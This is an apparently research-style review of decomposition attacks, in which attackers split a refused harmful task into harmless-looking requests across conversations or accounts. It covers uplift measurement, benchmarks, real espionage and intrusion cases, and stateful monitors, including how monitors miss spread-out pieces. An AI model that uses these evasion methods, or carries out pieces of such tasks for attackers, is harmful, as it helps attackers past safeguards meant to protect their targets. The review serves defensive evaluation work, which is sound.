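# Evaluating defences against decomposition attacks by better-resourced attackers

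## What is a decomposition attack, and why do checks on single requests miss it?

A decomposition attack obtains help that an AI service would refuse to give as a whole by asking for it in pieces. For example, suppose a school tells its AI tutor not to design complete robots for a robotics competition. A pupil who wants a design anyway asks on Monday which battery suits a small vehicle, on Tuesday how strong a motor must be to move a given weight, and on Thursday how a distance sensor reports its readings. The tutor answers each question because pupils who aren't designing robots ask such things too. The pupil then works out the design at home from the three answers.

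In a decomposition attack, the attacker splits the parent task, which is the whole harmful task that the service would refuse, into sub-requests that look acceptable one at a time. The service answers them, and the attacker combines the answers elsewhere. Attackers may split and combine by hand, or use a weaker model on their own machine for both. They also don't have to plan every sub-request in advance. *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure in which the attacker's model writes a batch of sub-questions, keeps the useful parts of the replies, and uses them to write the next batch. After a fixed number of rounds, the model assembles the final answer.

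Decomposition attacks don't suit every harmful task. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes a task in its test set only if the service refuses it when asked outright, the attacker's own model fails at it without help, and that model can still split it into two or more requests that a filter ought to allow when each arrives alone. If the attacker's model could do the task unaided, the test would count successes that didn't depend on the service. Evaluators can also check whether the pieces look harmless. For *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a benchmark of 253 harmful tasks with an average of six sub-requests each, three guard models (models that label text as safe or unsafe) judged every sub-request without seeing the parent task or the other sub-requests, and human readers checked a random sample of 150.

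### Why a sharper filter does not help

Most services rely on stateless defences, which judge each request or conversation by itself. A more intelligent filter would still miss the pieces of an attack, as an example in *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) shows. An impostor who wants a remote job under a fake identity asks for help with cover letters and interview questions, as many honest applicants do. Even a filter that understood the request perfectly could not tell the impostor from an honest applicant, because the text doesn't show how the answer will be used.

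Sun and colleagues call the honest applicant's request a matched control, meaning a benign request for the same piece of help that an attack needs, from someone who will not combine it with the other pieces. The provider can refuse all such requests, or some of them at random, but honest users are then refused at the same rate as attackers. Suppose a parent task has six sub-requests, and a filter that cannot tell attackers from honest users blocks one in ten such requests. An attacker who gives up after the first block gets all six answers with probability 0.9⁶, about 53 per cent, while one honest request in ten fails. If the filter blocks one in a hundred, the most that Sun and colleagues tolerate for matched controls in their tests, the same attacker's chance rises to 94 per cent.

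The argument holds strictly only when the two requests are alike. If an attacker splits a task clumsily, the sub-requests may still show traces of its purpose. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence based on the faint features that sub-requests inherit from a common goal. When a feature is too faint to justify refusing one request, it becomes useful only once the provider combines evidence from several requests, so the defence is no longer a check on single requests.

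Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, called the technique "mosaic prompts". They reasoned that a forbidden text consists of permissible parts and a structure that joins them, so a filter that checks the parts one at a time never checks the structure. A footnote credits Isaac Asimov with a very similar trick, in which several robots forbidden to harm humans carry out innocent-looking shares of a poisoning. The paper also notes that the attacker must know how the parts fit together, and that parts can be too small to teach anything. For example, a service that supplies single letters is no help, because the attacker would already need to know the text to spell it. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, then showed that some of the parts can themselves be harmful. The attacker gives the hard but harmless parts to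 a strong model that refuses misuse and the easy but harmful parts to a weak model that does not refuse, without circumventing any of the strong model's safeguards. The name "decomposition attack" comes from *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, which circulated from 2024 and automated the whole procedure.

Decomposition attacks call for different tests from jailbreaks and gradual escalation. A jailbreak disguises a forbidden request so that the model produces forbidden text. Gradual escalation starts a conversation with an innocent request and moves in small steps to something the model would have refused at the start. Both leave a forbidden answer in the transcript, where a good enough reader could find it, but a decomposition attack can succeed without producing one. The usual jailbreak test checks whether the model's output belongs to a forbidden set, so a service could pass every such test and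 still give an attacker all the help he wanted. Glukhov and colleagues instead measure how much more confident the attacker has become in the correct answer to the forbidden question.

### What the provider can tie together

The defender's problem gets harder as the provider can connect less of the traffic. In the easiest setting, the attacker sends all the sub-requests in one conversation, and a monitor (a model or program that reads traffic and decides what to allow, block or send for review) can read the whole conversation. In a harder setting, the attacker spreads them over several sessions of one account. A monitor that starts afresh with each session misses the pattern, but the provider can still link the requests by keeping a record for the account and checking it. In the hardest setting, the sub-requests come from many accounts with no visible connection. The provider then has only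 indirect signs, such as similar content or timing, and a later section covers the proof that these can fail completely.

Sun and colleagues use the term linkable group for a set of requests that the service can tell belong together. They stress that one attacker may hold many groups and that one group may contain requests from several people. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an example of the second case, in which attackers used stolen API keys, the codes that identify a customer's software to the service. Their requests arrived under the legitimate owner's name and were mixed with the owner's.

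A stateful defence keeps a record of earlier requests and judges new ones together with them. Writers disagree about whether this includes monitors that read a whole conversation but remember nothing beyond it. Sun and colleagues group these monitors with stateful systems, while Brown and colleagues treat them as the standard kind that their own design is meant to improve on. The stricter usage, which calls such monitors stateless, is more useful to an evaluator because it draws attention to what the record covers. According to the survey in *TwinGate* (2026), early work on stateful defence concentrated on single sessions. Good results in that setting are weak evidence that a defence would stop an attacker with fifty accounts.

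Brown and colleagues used difficult cybersecurity exercises to test a monitor that scored one transcript at a time. It caught practically every attack that split its work within a single context, but only about 20 per cent of those that spread the work over separate contexts and accounts, at modest false-alarm rates. The monitor was GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025. A stronger model might do better on pieces that retain some trace of their purpose, but it would do no better on pieces that retain none.

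### How to count attacks and false alarms

On the attacker's side, the unit is the campaign, which is one complete attempt at a parent task, including all its requests, retries and accounts. The attack success rate is the share of parent tasks that the attacker completes despite the defence. Sun and colleagues count a task as complete when the attacker holds every necessary piece. They average within families of related tasks first, so that a family with many near-copies does not dominate the result. Brown and colleagues instead report the share of campaigns in which the monitor refuses at least one harmful request. A campaign can count as caught by this measure and still succeed, for example if the attacker rewords the refused request, resends it from another account and completes the task.

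False alarms need the same care. The false-alarm rate is the share of benign requests or conversations that the defence blocks or flags, and the choice between requests and conversations changes the number a good deal. If a defence wrongly blocks 0.5 per cent of requests, and its errors fall independently, then about 9.5 per cent of twenty-request conversations contain at least one wrongful block. Brown and colleagues count conversations. Sun and colleagues count requests, and keep separate rates for matched controls and for ordinary background traffic, which they combine as

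overall rate = π × (rate for matched controls) + (1 − π) × (rate for background traffic),

where π is the share of benign requests that ask for a piece some attack could use. The separation matters because π is likely to be small. Suppose it is 1 per cent, and the defence blocks 20 per cent of matched controls and 0.5 per cent of everything else. The overall rate is then about 0.7 per cent, which looks tolerable, although the defence turns away a fifth of the honest requests for exactly the kind of help at issue.

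All these rates also depend on how the attacker behaves. An adaptive attacker knows about the defence and changes the attack in response. Attackers can learn about the defence just by seeing which requests are blocked, so Sun and colleagues analyse an attacker who fixes every request in advance separately from one who retries and learns from the blocks. Attack success rates can be compared only if each is reported with a description of the attacker.

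### Evidence from real attacks

Real attackers also split their work. The best-documented case comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, detected an operation by a group it labels GTG-1002 and believes to be Chinese and state-sponsored. The group targeted roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Claude Code, the company's programming agent, did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The group's software broke each intrusion into technical tasks that "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation", gave them to sub-agents without the wider context, and collected the results across sessions. Claude did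 some of the splitting itself, whereas in the textbook scheme that step happens out of the provider's reach. The operators also posed as employees of security firms who were testing defences. Anthropic's shorter public account describes both the splitting and this deception as jailbreaking.

How Anthropic detected the attackers is less clear than later retellings suggest. Brown and colleagues write that Anthropic identified the misuse by combining evidence from separate sessions, which would make the case a success for stateful detection. Anthropic itself reported that the "sustained nature of the attack" triggered detection, and that its investigators then spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as they identified them. They may well have combined evidence across sessions during those ten days, but this may not have raised the first alarm. At its peak the operation sent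 thousands of requests, often several a second, a signal that a slower attacker would not have given.

The GTG-1002 case supports the view that the danger came more from how the steps were combined than from the steps themselves. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) classified the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned, using the techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of how attackers operate. GTG-1002 received the highest possible risk score, yet it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk actors. It differed from them in how it chained the techniques together. By September 2026, Anthropic reported that this way of working had spread to every class of actor its team had investigated, from state services to lone individuals.

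*Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026 by Cisco's security-research arm, Talos, draws on prompt logs from attackers' own machines. Programming assistants such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor save these logs on the computer where they run, and Talos collected ones that criminals had left behind. It lists splitting risky work across sessions and files as one of several effective ways past safeguards. An unverified claim to own the target was among the most common. The clearest case of splitting is a toolkit called Hephaestus, which carried out intrusions unattended over several months. It divided the work among more than a dozen specialised agents, none of which had the full objective. Talos found successful compromises, mostly in Southeast Asia, and little or no sign that a model had objected.

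These cases don't show how common the practice is. Talos gives neither the size of its collection nor a count of methods, and its material comes from criminals who had accidentally exposed it online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). Anthropic can observe only the use of Claude, and it describes the cases in its 2026 report as notable and novel, not typical misuse. Guru and colleagues chose their 832 accounts because the record of each was detailed enough to classify. All three selections favour attackers who left a lot of evidence, so a campaign with well-separated pieces and careful operators would probably appear in none of them. The cases also don't show how much splitting contributed, because the same people lied about who they were, and sometimes the lie was enough. Measuring the effect of splitting requires running the same attacker on the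 same tasks with and without it.

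## How much does an attacker gain by splitting a task?

Splitting a task takes effort, and the effort pays only if the service supplies help that the attacker could not have had otherwise. Evaluators call the size of that help uplift, meaning how much better the attacker does with the protected service than without it. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, a revised version of the paper with the fake job applicant, write it as a difference between two rates on the same tasks:

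uplift = (share of tasks that the attacker completes with the service) − (share that his own model completes alone).

If an attack completes 70 per cent of its tasks, an attacker whose own model completes 10 per cent gains 60 percentage points, while one whose model completes 65 per cent gains only 5.

### Which tasks can show a gain

A task can show uplift from splitting only if the service refuses the parent task, the attacker's own model fails at it alone, and a strong model without restrictions could do it. Sun and colleagues set the first two conditions for their test tasks.

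Many safety tests use tasks that the attacker's own model can already do. Brown and colleagues found that most models they tried, including weak ones, scored above 80 per cent on the chemical, biological and cybercrime tasks of HarmBench, a widely used jailbreak benchmark. The same problem can arise with harder questions. Qwen3-235B, a large open model, scored 73 per cent both on its own and when the attacker used it with GPT-5. The measured gain from GPT-5 was therefore zero, give or take six points, but an evaluator who reported only the combined score would have made the attack look serious.

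An attacker could also use a search engine. In January 2025 a man blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel after asking ChatGPT separate questions, including whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. Brown and colleagues open their paper with this case. It is an example of scattered, harmless-looking requests, but not clearly of uplift, because a web search would also answer the fireworks question.

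If the service doesn't refuse the parent task, the attacker has no reason to split it. Two Claude models from 2024 and 2025 refused fewer than 0.1 per cent of the questions in WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, and splitting the questions produced fewer correct answers than asking them directly. A test built on such questions makes the attack look useless, and it can't measure a defence because the attacker can get the answers without splitting.

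If an evaluation includes tasks that even a strong unrestricted model can't do, every defence looks better than it is. In *Divide, Consult, Conquer*, a Microsoft study, Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 a set of 43 hacking tasks with no restrictions beyond its maker's own, and it solved 14. An evaluator who kept all 43 would have credited the defence with 29 failures it did not cause.

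When a service refuses a task, outside evaluators struggle to show that the same model could have done it. Providers often have a version of the model without safety training, but outsiders don't. Evaluators have used substitutes, though these weaken the results. Brown and colleagues used other strong models, while Russinovich and colleagues kept the same model and added a written policy telling it to refuse.

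The first experiments, by Jones and colleagues in 2024, came before this test and tried two ways of splitting a task. In one, a person found a natural division of the task. In the other, a weak model wrote harmless related tasks, the strong model solved them, and the weak model used the solutions as worked examples for the original task. The goals were vulnerable code, hacking scripts, explicit images and manipulative tweets. Combinations of models succeeded much more often than either model alone, sometimes ten times as often. Brown and colleagues later objected that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did not refuse the paper's example hacking-script tasks. If so, an attacker with access to those newer models could have requested the scripts directly. The experiments still showed that testing each model by itself can miss what two models achieve together.

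### Gains in knowledge

Brown and colleagues built a question set, Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses (BSD), to meet all three conditions. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions into more harmful ones on the same subjects. They kept a question only if three strong, permissive models agreed on the answer, Claude refused it, and two weaker models got it wrong in at least four of five runs. In the main account, they started with 4,800 candidates, and 4,042 were left after the agreement check, 1,227 after the refusal check, and 50 biosecurity questions after the difficulty check. Only about one in 25 of the questions that Claude refused was hard enough for Claude's help to matter. An appendix gives the number of candidates as 7,500, over three rounds. The same procedure yielded 15 cybersecurity questions.

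The attacker used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to split the questions and combine the answers, making twelve calls to the service per question. When asked directly, GPT-5 answered only 1.3 per cent of the biosecurity questions correctly, because it refused nearly all of them. The best of four jailbreaks raised this to 18.7 per cent, and splitting raised it to 50.6 per cent. o3-mini already answered 77.7 per cent correctly when asked directly. Splitting raised this only to 81.2 per cent, and a jailbreak did better. Splitting therefore helps most against the services that refuse most. The gains on cybersecurity questions were smaller, partly because the services refused fewer of them.

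Splitting the questions scored 49 points higher than asking GPT-5 outright, and this gap measures how well the attack gets past refusals. GPT-5 itself added less to the attacker's score. The questions have four options, so guessing alone scores about 25 per cent. Qwen2.5-7B scored between 27.6 and 33.2 per cent when it split the questions, answered the pieces and combined the answers without a strong model. Compared with that baseline, GPT-5 added roughly 17 to 23 points. That is still substantial, but the gain is in picking the right option from a list, and the answer key is based on agreement between models, when expert judgement would be better.

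The baseline is harder to interpret for larger open models. Llama-3.1-405B appeared to gain 37 points from GPT-5, but it scored only 34 per cent alone because it refused many of the questions. An attacker can remove the refusals from an open model, so a fair baseline would be higher and the gain smaller. Qwen2.5-72B, which scored 68 per cent alone, gained 10 points.

### Gains in carrying out whole operations

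Many harmful tasks require actions as well as knowledge. DecompBench, the benchmark in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, places an AI agent in a simulated company with databases, a code repository, a messaging service and file storage. The researchers wrote 101 task templates in eight categories, including data theft, financial crime and tampering with audit records, and generated 253 tasks from them. GPT-4o then split the tasks into sub-requests. The agent received these one at a time with its conversation history wiped, but its changes to the company's systems stayed in place.

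Six of the seven agents refused between 88.3 and 96.4 per cent of the whole tasks. When the tasks were split, the same agents refused at least one piece in only 5.5 to 16.6 per cent of tasks. The success rate of attacks on these agents rose from at most 2.8 per cent to between 42.7 and 68.3 per cent. Fixed rules checked about three quarters of the success conditions, such as whether a certain database row existed, so these results depend less on an AI judge than most in this field.

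The three guard models labelled about 97 per cent of the sub-requests benign, and human readers agreed with the guards on 95 to 99 per cent of the sample. Each task has six sub-requests, so if the remaining 3 per cent were distributed independently, about one task in six would contain at least one that a guard model flags (1 − 0.97⁶ ≈ 0.17). The guards also judged each sub-request by its wording alone, but some refer to files that earlier ones created. A monitor that opened those files might detect more.

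DecompBench is a weaker measure of uplift than its success rates suggest. Its baseline for an attacker working alone is an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with refusals removed, which completed none of the tasks. But GPT-4o did the planning in the split runs, so the attacker with help also had a better planner. Qwen3-Coder-30B, one of the seven agents tested, is a more realistic baseline because it is an open model that an attacker can run himself. It completed 15.7 per cent of the whole tasks and 32.0 per cent of the split ones. For an attacker who can already run the pieces on that model, switching to one of the other six agents added about 11 to 36 percentage points.

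The Qwen results also show that splitting helps because short, definite instructions are easier to follow. More than 70 per cent of Qwen's failures on whole tasks were mistakes, not refusals, yet its success rate doubled when the tasks were split. Comparing whole tasks with split ones therefore combines the gain from evading refusals with the gain from simpler instructions. Testing both versions on a strong model that never refuses would separate the two, but the main experiments include no such model.

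### How much depends on the attacker's own model

Russinovich and colleagues separated most of these effects. In their attack, which they call capability laundering, a model on the attacker's machine works on the parent task and queries a stronger commercial model for the missing piece when it gets stuck. The commercial model receives each query without the parent task or its own earlier answers. They ran each local model twice, once with access to the commercial model and once without. Both runs used the same supporting software (working notes, command tools and error recovery), so any benefit from the software cancels out.

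The tasks came from two cybersecurity benchmarks, CyBench and BountyBench. CyBench consists of capture-the-flag exercises, which are competition puzzles where the player breaks into a prepared system to recover a hidden string. BountyBench tasks require a working attack on a known flaw in real software. A task counted as a candidate for uplift only if the commercial model solved it without the added policy and refused it with the policy, and the local model failed it in three attempts without help. The table shows how many candidates each local model then solved with help, again within three attempts.

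| Attacker's local model | CyBench, help from GPT-5.5 | CyBench, help from Opus 4.8 | BountyBench, help from GPT-5.5 | BountyBench, help from Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 8 of 14 | 7 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 2 of 3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 of 16 | 4 of 11 | 0 of 9 | 1 of 4 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 6 of 21 | 6 of 15 | 0 of 22 | 0 of 13 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 2 of 21 | 4 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 1 of 8 |

The gain from splitting a task depended heavily on which Gemma model the attacker used. GPT-5.5 could solve 32 of the 43 CyBench tasks. Of those 32, the 31-billion-parameter Gemma solved 18 alone and 26 with GPT-5.5's help, while the 12-billion-parameter Gemma solved 11 alone and 13 with help. An evaluator who tested GPT-5.5 with only the smaller Gemma would have concluded that splitting hardly matters. The counts are small, so the confidence intervals are wide. With help, the larger Gemma solved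 8 of the 14 tasks it had not solved alone (95 per cent confidence interval 29 to 82 per cent), and the smaller solved 2 of 21 (1 to 30 per cent).

Model size only partly explains how much a model gains from a stronger model's help. Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-27B each solved 14 of the 43 BountyBench tasks alone, but with GPT-5.5's help Gemma solved three more and Qwen solved no more. On one task the researchers followed closely, Gemma worked out what it was missing, asked three questions, tested each answer and finished the task. Muse-Glimmer asked Opus 4.8 between 18 and 27 questions per attempt and failed every time. It kept asking Opus to read files that only Muse-Glimmer could open, and it asked again about facts it had already received.

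A local model can thus be too weak to use the help, as the smaller Gemma mostly was, or strong enough not to need it, as Qwen3-235B was on the BSD questions. How capable the model must be to benefit depends on the task. The seven-billion-parameter model in the BSD tests gained about 20 points because combining a few facts into a multiple-choice answer takes little capability. An uplift figure therefore applies to a particular attacker, service and kind of task, and it goes out of date when better open models appear.

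Three features of the design may inflate the numbers. The first is luck. The researchers selected tasks that the local model had failed three times, then gave it three more attempts with help, but they did not give it three more without help. A model that solves a certain task in one attempt out of five has a 51 per cent chance of failing three times running, which makes the task a candidate. It then has a 49 per cent chance of solving the task at least once in three fresh attempts without help. The low scores of the weaker models suggest that luck alone produces few successes, but it may matter more for a stronger model, which probably has more tasks that it can solve only some of the time. Rerunning the candidates without help would show how much of the gain is due to luck.

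The added policy matters more, because GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 solved every candidate task when asked outright with their makers' safeguards in place, so a real attacker had no need to split them. The policy created the refusals that made these tasks candidates. As Russinovich and colleagues point out, it also made the test stricter for the sub-requests, because the commercial model received it with each one. The study shows that a model instructed to withhold a capability will still provide it in pieces, but it doesn't measure how much the commercial safeguards of 2026 withhold.

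Competition puzzles are also an imperfect proxy for real harm. They have a known solution and no defenders, and solving one harms nobody. BountyBench is more realistic because it uses real software, and the attackers gained less there. But the local model still received a written report of the flaw and attacked an isolated copy. Neither test covers finding a target, avoiding detection or dealing with people who respond.

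Russinovich and colleagues also tested requests about biological weapons. Commercial safeguards blocked too many direct requests for them to use the same design, so an AI judge scored written plans out of 100 against a human expert's criteria. The local model averaged 62.3 alone, 75.3 with the supporting software, and 83.1 with both the software and GPT-5.5's help. The paper's abstract compares the first and last scores, but GPT-5.5 added only 7.8 of the 20.8 points between them. Some of the other 13 points may reflect writing to the marking criteria, because the software gave the local model information about them. GPT-5.5's help made the most difference where the missing knowledge has ordinary scientific uses, and little or none where the sub-requests revealed their purpose.

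### Does a more capable service give the attacker more?

If uplift comes from the service's ability, it might grow with every new model. In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examine this with a theorem and an experiment. They also present a defence that searches for related requests across sessions.

The theorem compares a deployed model with an imaginary reference model that has learned its training data perfectly. Suppose an attacker asks k permitted questions and combines the answers. Let R be the probability that he ends up with something forbidden when the deployed model answers, and R* the same probability when the reference model answers. Let Δ be the excess loss, a measure of how far the deployed model's answers are from the reference model's, averaged over questions. Then

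|R − R*| ≤ √(kΔ/2).

The gap between the deployed risk and the reference risk is at most √(kΔ/2), where k is the number of independent answers and Δ is the excess loss. The proof has three steps. First, the differences in the k answers add up to kΔ. Second, combining the answers can't increase this total, because the combiner uses only the answers. Third, by Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, two distributions that differ by D can disagree about the probability of any event by at most √(D/2).

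With five questions and an excess loss of 0.01, the two risks differ by at most √0.025, or about 0.16. With an excess loss of 0.1, the limit is √0.25, or 0.5. At 0.4 the limit is 1, which is uninformative because no two probabilities can differ by more than that. The excess loss is measured over a whole answer, so an answer of 100 tokens (the word fragments that models process) reaches 0.4 at an average of 0.004 per token. Real models probably have a higher excess loss than this, in which case the bound puts no limit on their risk.

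Even a tight bound would not prove that risk rises with scale, as Liao and colleagues acknowledge, because it limits how far a model's risk can be above or below the reference risk. Suppose the reference risk is 0.30. A small model with an excess loss of 0.1 may have any risk from 0 to 0.80, and a larger one with an excess loss of 0.01 may have any risk from 0.14 to 0.46. Risk could therefore fall from 0.60 in the small model to 0.20 in the larger one. Nobody knows the reference risk for a real task, and it may be close to zero if the training data lacks the necessary pieces. Safety training complicates matters further, because it deliberately moves a model's answers away from those its training data would suggest.

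Liao and colleagues tested 600 harmful goals, 50 in each of 12 fields. A 14-billion-parameter model with its refusals removed split each goal into five neutrally worded questions and later combined the answers. The researchers varied only the model that answered the questions. They compared three sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and three of Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion, with DeepSeek-Chat and GPT-5.2 for reference. Four AI judges compared pairs of finished texts for the same goal, and a model won if at least three judges thought the text built from its answers gave more practical help. In both families, the larger models generally beat the smallest.

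This is evidence that better answers combine into a more useful whole, at least when the result is a written answer. Carrying out tasks may follow a different pattern. On DecompBench, GPT-5.6 Sol completed fewer split tasks than the older and smaller GPT-5-mini, and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer than Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers read the transcripts and attributed this to overthinking. They ran the largest models only once, so the ranking could change, but the results don't support a simple rule that attackers gain more from every stronger model.

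The scaling experiment also lacks a run in which the attacker gets no help, so it ranks the answering models without measuring uplift. A second set of scores, for which the judges marked each text by itself from 0 to 1, suggests that this matters. Texts written using GPT-5.2's answers averaged 0.98, but those written using answers from the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 still averaged 0.85. Each judge gave the maximum mark in more than two thirds of cases. Either many of the goals were easy or the judges were lenient, and either way the scale leaves little room to measure what a strong service adds.

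### AI judges and partial refusals

Much of this evidence depends on AI judges, which don't always agree. When Liao and colleagues compared the largest Qwen3 with GPT-5.2, all four judges agreed on only 123 of the 600 goals. Fleiss' kappa, a statistic that is 0 when judges agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly, was 0.07. For other pairs it reached about 0.4. A low kappa doesn't always mean the judges are unreliable. In the comparison of the largest Qwen3 with the smallest, kappa was only 0.15 although the judges were unanimous on three quarters of the goals, because one side won so often that chance alone would produce high agreement. This doesn't explain the low kappa in the GPT-5.2 comparison, so that result is weak evidence.

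Judges could agree and still be wrong. Russinovich and colleagues used Grok-4.3 as the judge in their biology tests, and it was also one of the two commercial models that supplied the help. Texts written with GPT-5.5's help received the same average mark as those written with Grok's, so there is no obvious sign of bias. But a judge can give a plan a high mark for being specific and confident even if the plan would fail in practice. Neither study had anyone carry out the plans, for good reason, and Liao and colleagues had no human experts check the marks.

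Refusals are hard to count because a model can partly refuse a question and still help the attacker. Liao and colleagues sorted the answers to the split questions into full refusals, partial refusals that still contained something useful, and answers with no refusal. GPT-5.2 fully refused 1.8 per cent of the questions and partially refused 19.2 per cent, the highest partial rate of the eight models. In a typical partial refusal, the model declined to help with the harmful purpose, then described the legitimate version of the same activity in detail. An evaluator who counted both kinds as refusals would report that GPT-5.2 resisted 21 per cent of the questions, yet its answers were still among the most useful to the attacker. DeepSeek-Chat fully refused 11.1 per cent, gave the attacker's model less useful material, and did worse in the comparisons than its general ability would suggest.

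A partial refusal protects more on some tasks than on others. In DecompBench, an agent has to perform every step, and no task succeeded after the agent refused a step. When the task is to write a plan, the attacker's model can often fill in a refused part from what the service did supply. For text answers, an evaluator therefore learns more by giving the attacker's model everything the service returned, including refusals, and measuring what that model can then do.

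## How do defences connect the pieces, and how well have they done in tests?

A stateful defence must select which earlier requests to check alongside a new one. Researchers have tried four main designs: rereading a conversation each time it grows, searching past traffic for requests that share a hidden aim, recording the capabilities the service has already released, and grouping similar conversations from all accounts, then examining a group once enough suspicion has built up. The data a provider must store and link differs between designs and largely determines which attackers each can catch.

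### Rereading a growing conversation

The simplest design works when an attacker sends all the sub-requests in one conversation. Chen, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, use a small, cheap model to monitor the conversation. The model checks each new sub-request together with all the previous ones to see whether they serve a harmful goal. It needs to see only the current conversation and starts afresh when the user opens another, so it is still a stateless defence in the stricter usage.

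Chen and colleagues built DecomposedHarm, a set of 4,634 tasks for AI agents, image generators and question-answering models, each with a version split into harmless-looking steps. The split tasks succeeded against GPT-4o 87 per cent of the time on average. With a carefully written prompt, a small monitor reached a defence success rate of 93 per cent, better than the guard model Llama Guard 4 and the reasoning model o3-mini, while cutting costs by 90 per cent and delay by half. It also remained effective when the attacker mixed in many random tasks or used a program to search for attacks that work (automated red-teaming). They conclude that guarding against this kind of attack is "surprisingly easy".

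How much this burdens honest users depends on the false-alarm rate, which later work by other groups gives some idea of. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) used the 582 harmful and 583 benign tasks in the agent part of DecomposedHarm. The dataset contains only the user's side of each conversation, so they had the open model Gemma 4 write the agent's replies and tool outputs. A Gemma 4 monitor using one of Chen and colleagues' prompts flagged 94.4 per cent of the harmful conversations, at a threshold that allowed it to flag up to 10 per cent of the benign ones. The original result therefore roughly holds, but at a false-alarm rate that few services could accept.

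The same tests suggest that DecomposedHarm is easier to detect than a strict decomposition attack. A monitor that read only the agent's latest message still flagged 78.4 per cent of the harmful conversations under the same limit. That message may mention earlier steps, so the monitor had some indirect access to the history. Even so, many of the tasks must contain a single step that is recognisably harmful, unlike the pieces of a well-made attack.

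A conversation monitor does much worse when it cannot tell which requests belong to the same conversation. *TwinGate* tested one on a stream that mixed requests from many users without account labels. The monitor read a fixed window of recent requests, most of which would have come from unrelated people, and it blocked more than 10 per cent of benign requests.

### Retrieving earlier requests with the same aim

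When an attacker opens a new conversation for each piece, the defence first has to find the other pieces. Searching by topic works poorly. In the school robot example, the pupil's question about batteries resembles thousands of other battery questions more than his question about distance sensors. Liao and colleagues therefore trained a small text encoder, IntentAlign-MiniLM, to match requests by the task they might serve. An encoder turns a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Training taught this one to give similar embeddings to pieces of the same task and dissimilar embeddings to pieces of different tasks.

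The provider keeps a bank of past requests. When a new request arrives, the encoder finds the nearest few in the bank, and a general language model reads them alongside the new one. The language model infers what task the requests would serve together and labels that task harmful or benign.

Liao and colleagues tested this on decomposed tasks from Chen and colleagues' data, after another model had reworded the requests so that the encoder couldn't rely on shared phrasing. Their figures count single requests rather than campaigns. IntentAlign-MiniLM found 64.9 per cent of a request's companion pieces within its top ten results, against 58.8 per cent for an encoder more than 25 times its size. Llama-3.1-8B detected 49.5 per cent of harmful requests when given one neighbour and 76.5 per cent when given five. With five, 91.2 per cent of the requests it labelled harmful were pieces of a harmful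 task.

Better search would probably have added little in this test. When Liao and colleagues gave Llama five true companion pieces, chosen at random, it recognised 77.5 per cent of harmful requests, one percentage point more than with the pieces the encoder chose. In most of the remaining misses, the judge had relevant pieces but still failed to recognise the request as harmful.

Search matters more on a live service, where the bank also holds everyone else's requests. When Liao and colleagues added 50,000 real requests from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, the encoder's top result still came from the right task 95.7 per cent of the time. The figure fell to 77.2 per cent when they added, for each request, five similar-looking requests from other tasks. With further competing tasks in the bank as well, the encoders they compared found the right task for 88.0 to 95.7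 per cent of benign requests but for only 51.3 to 62.2 per cent of harmful ones. Similar-looking requests are thus a bigger problem than the volume of traffic, and they interfere most with searches on harmful requests, which the defence is meant to catch.

The design requires the text of past requests from separate sessions, which raises questions of privacy and consent. If the provider searches only within one account, an attacker with several accounts evades detection. Liao and colleagues acknowledge both problems and describe their system as a tool for monitoring and triage, not a complete defence.

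*TwinGate* describes a retrieval system that searches a single store of every user's requests, without using accounts, sessions or network addresses to identify users. An ordinary encoder first checks whether the new request nearly repeats an old one. If so, the system repeats its old decision. If not, a second encoder, trained to group requests by malicious aim, looks for the closest earlier request, and the system blocks the new one if the two are similar enough. The first piece of an attack always gets through, because the store holds nothing for it to match.

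Training the second encoder was the difficult part, because the pieces of one attack may have almost nothing in common on the surface. The researchers included the full malicious goal in the training data as a common reference point and trained the encoder to pull every piece towards it. They used benign requests only to push the malicious groups away. When they also trained the encoder to pull benign requests together, performance collapsed.

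The dataset holds 3.62 million requests, including the pieces of 8,681 malicious goals, a tenth of which the researchers kept for testing. *TwinGate* reports that the system blocked at least one piece for more than 76 per cent of malicious goals while blocking fewer than 0.2 per cent of benign requests. In a further test, the first block came on average at request 2.65, so the attacker already had one or two answers. Requiring three matching requests instead of one before a block moved the average to 4.11 and cut the share of goals detected from 77 to 51 per cent.

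The researchers also tested the system with an automated attacker, which succeeded on about 99 per cent of goals without the defence and on 9 per cent with it. Rewording every piece raised this to 16 per cent, and optimising the text against the encoder's weights raised it to 18 per cent. Extra attempts barely helped, because the failed ones stayed in the store and made later pieces easier to match.

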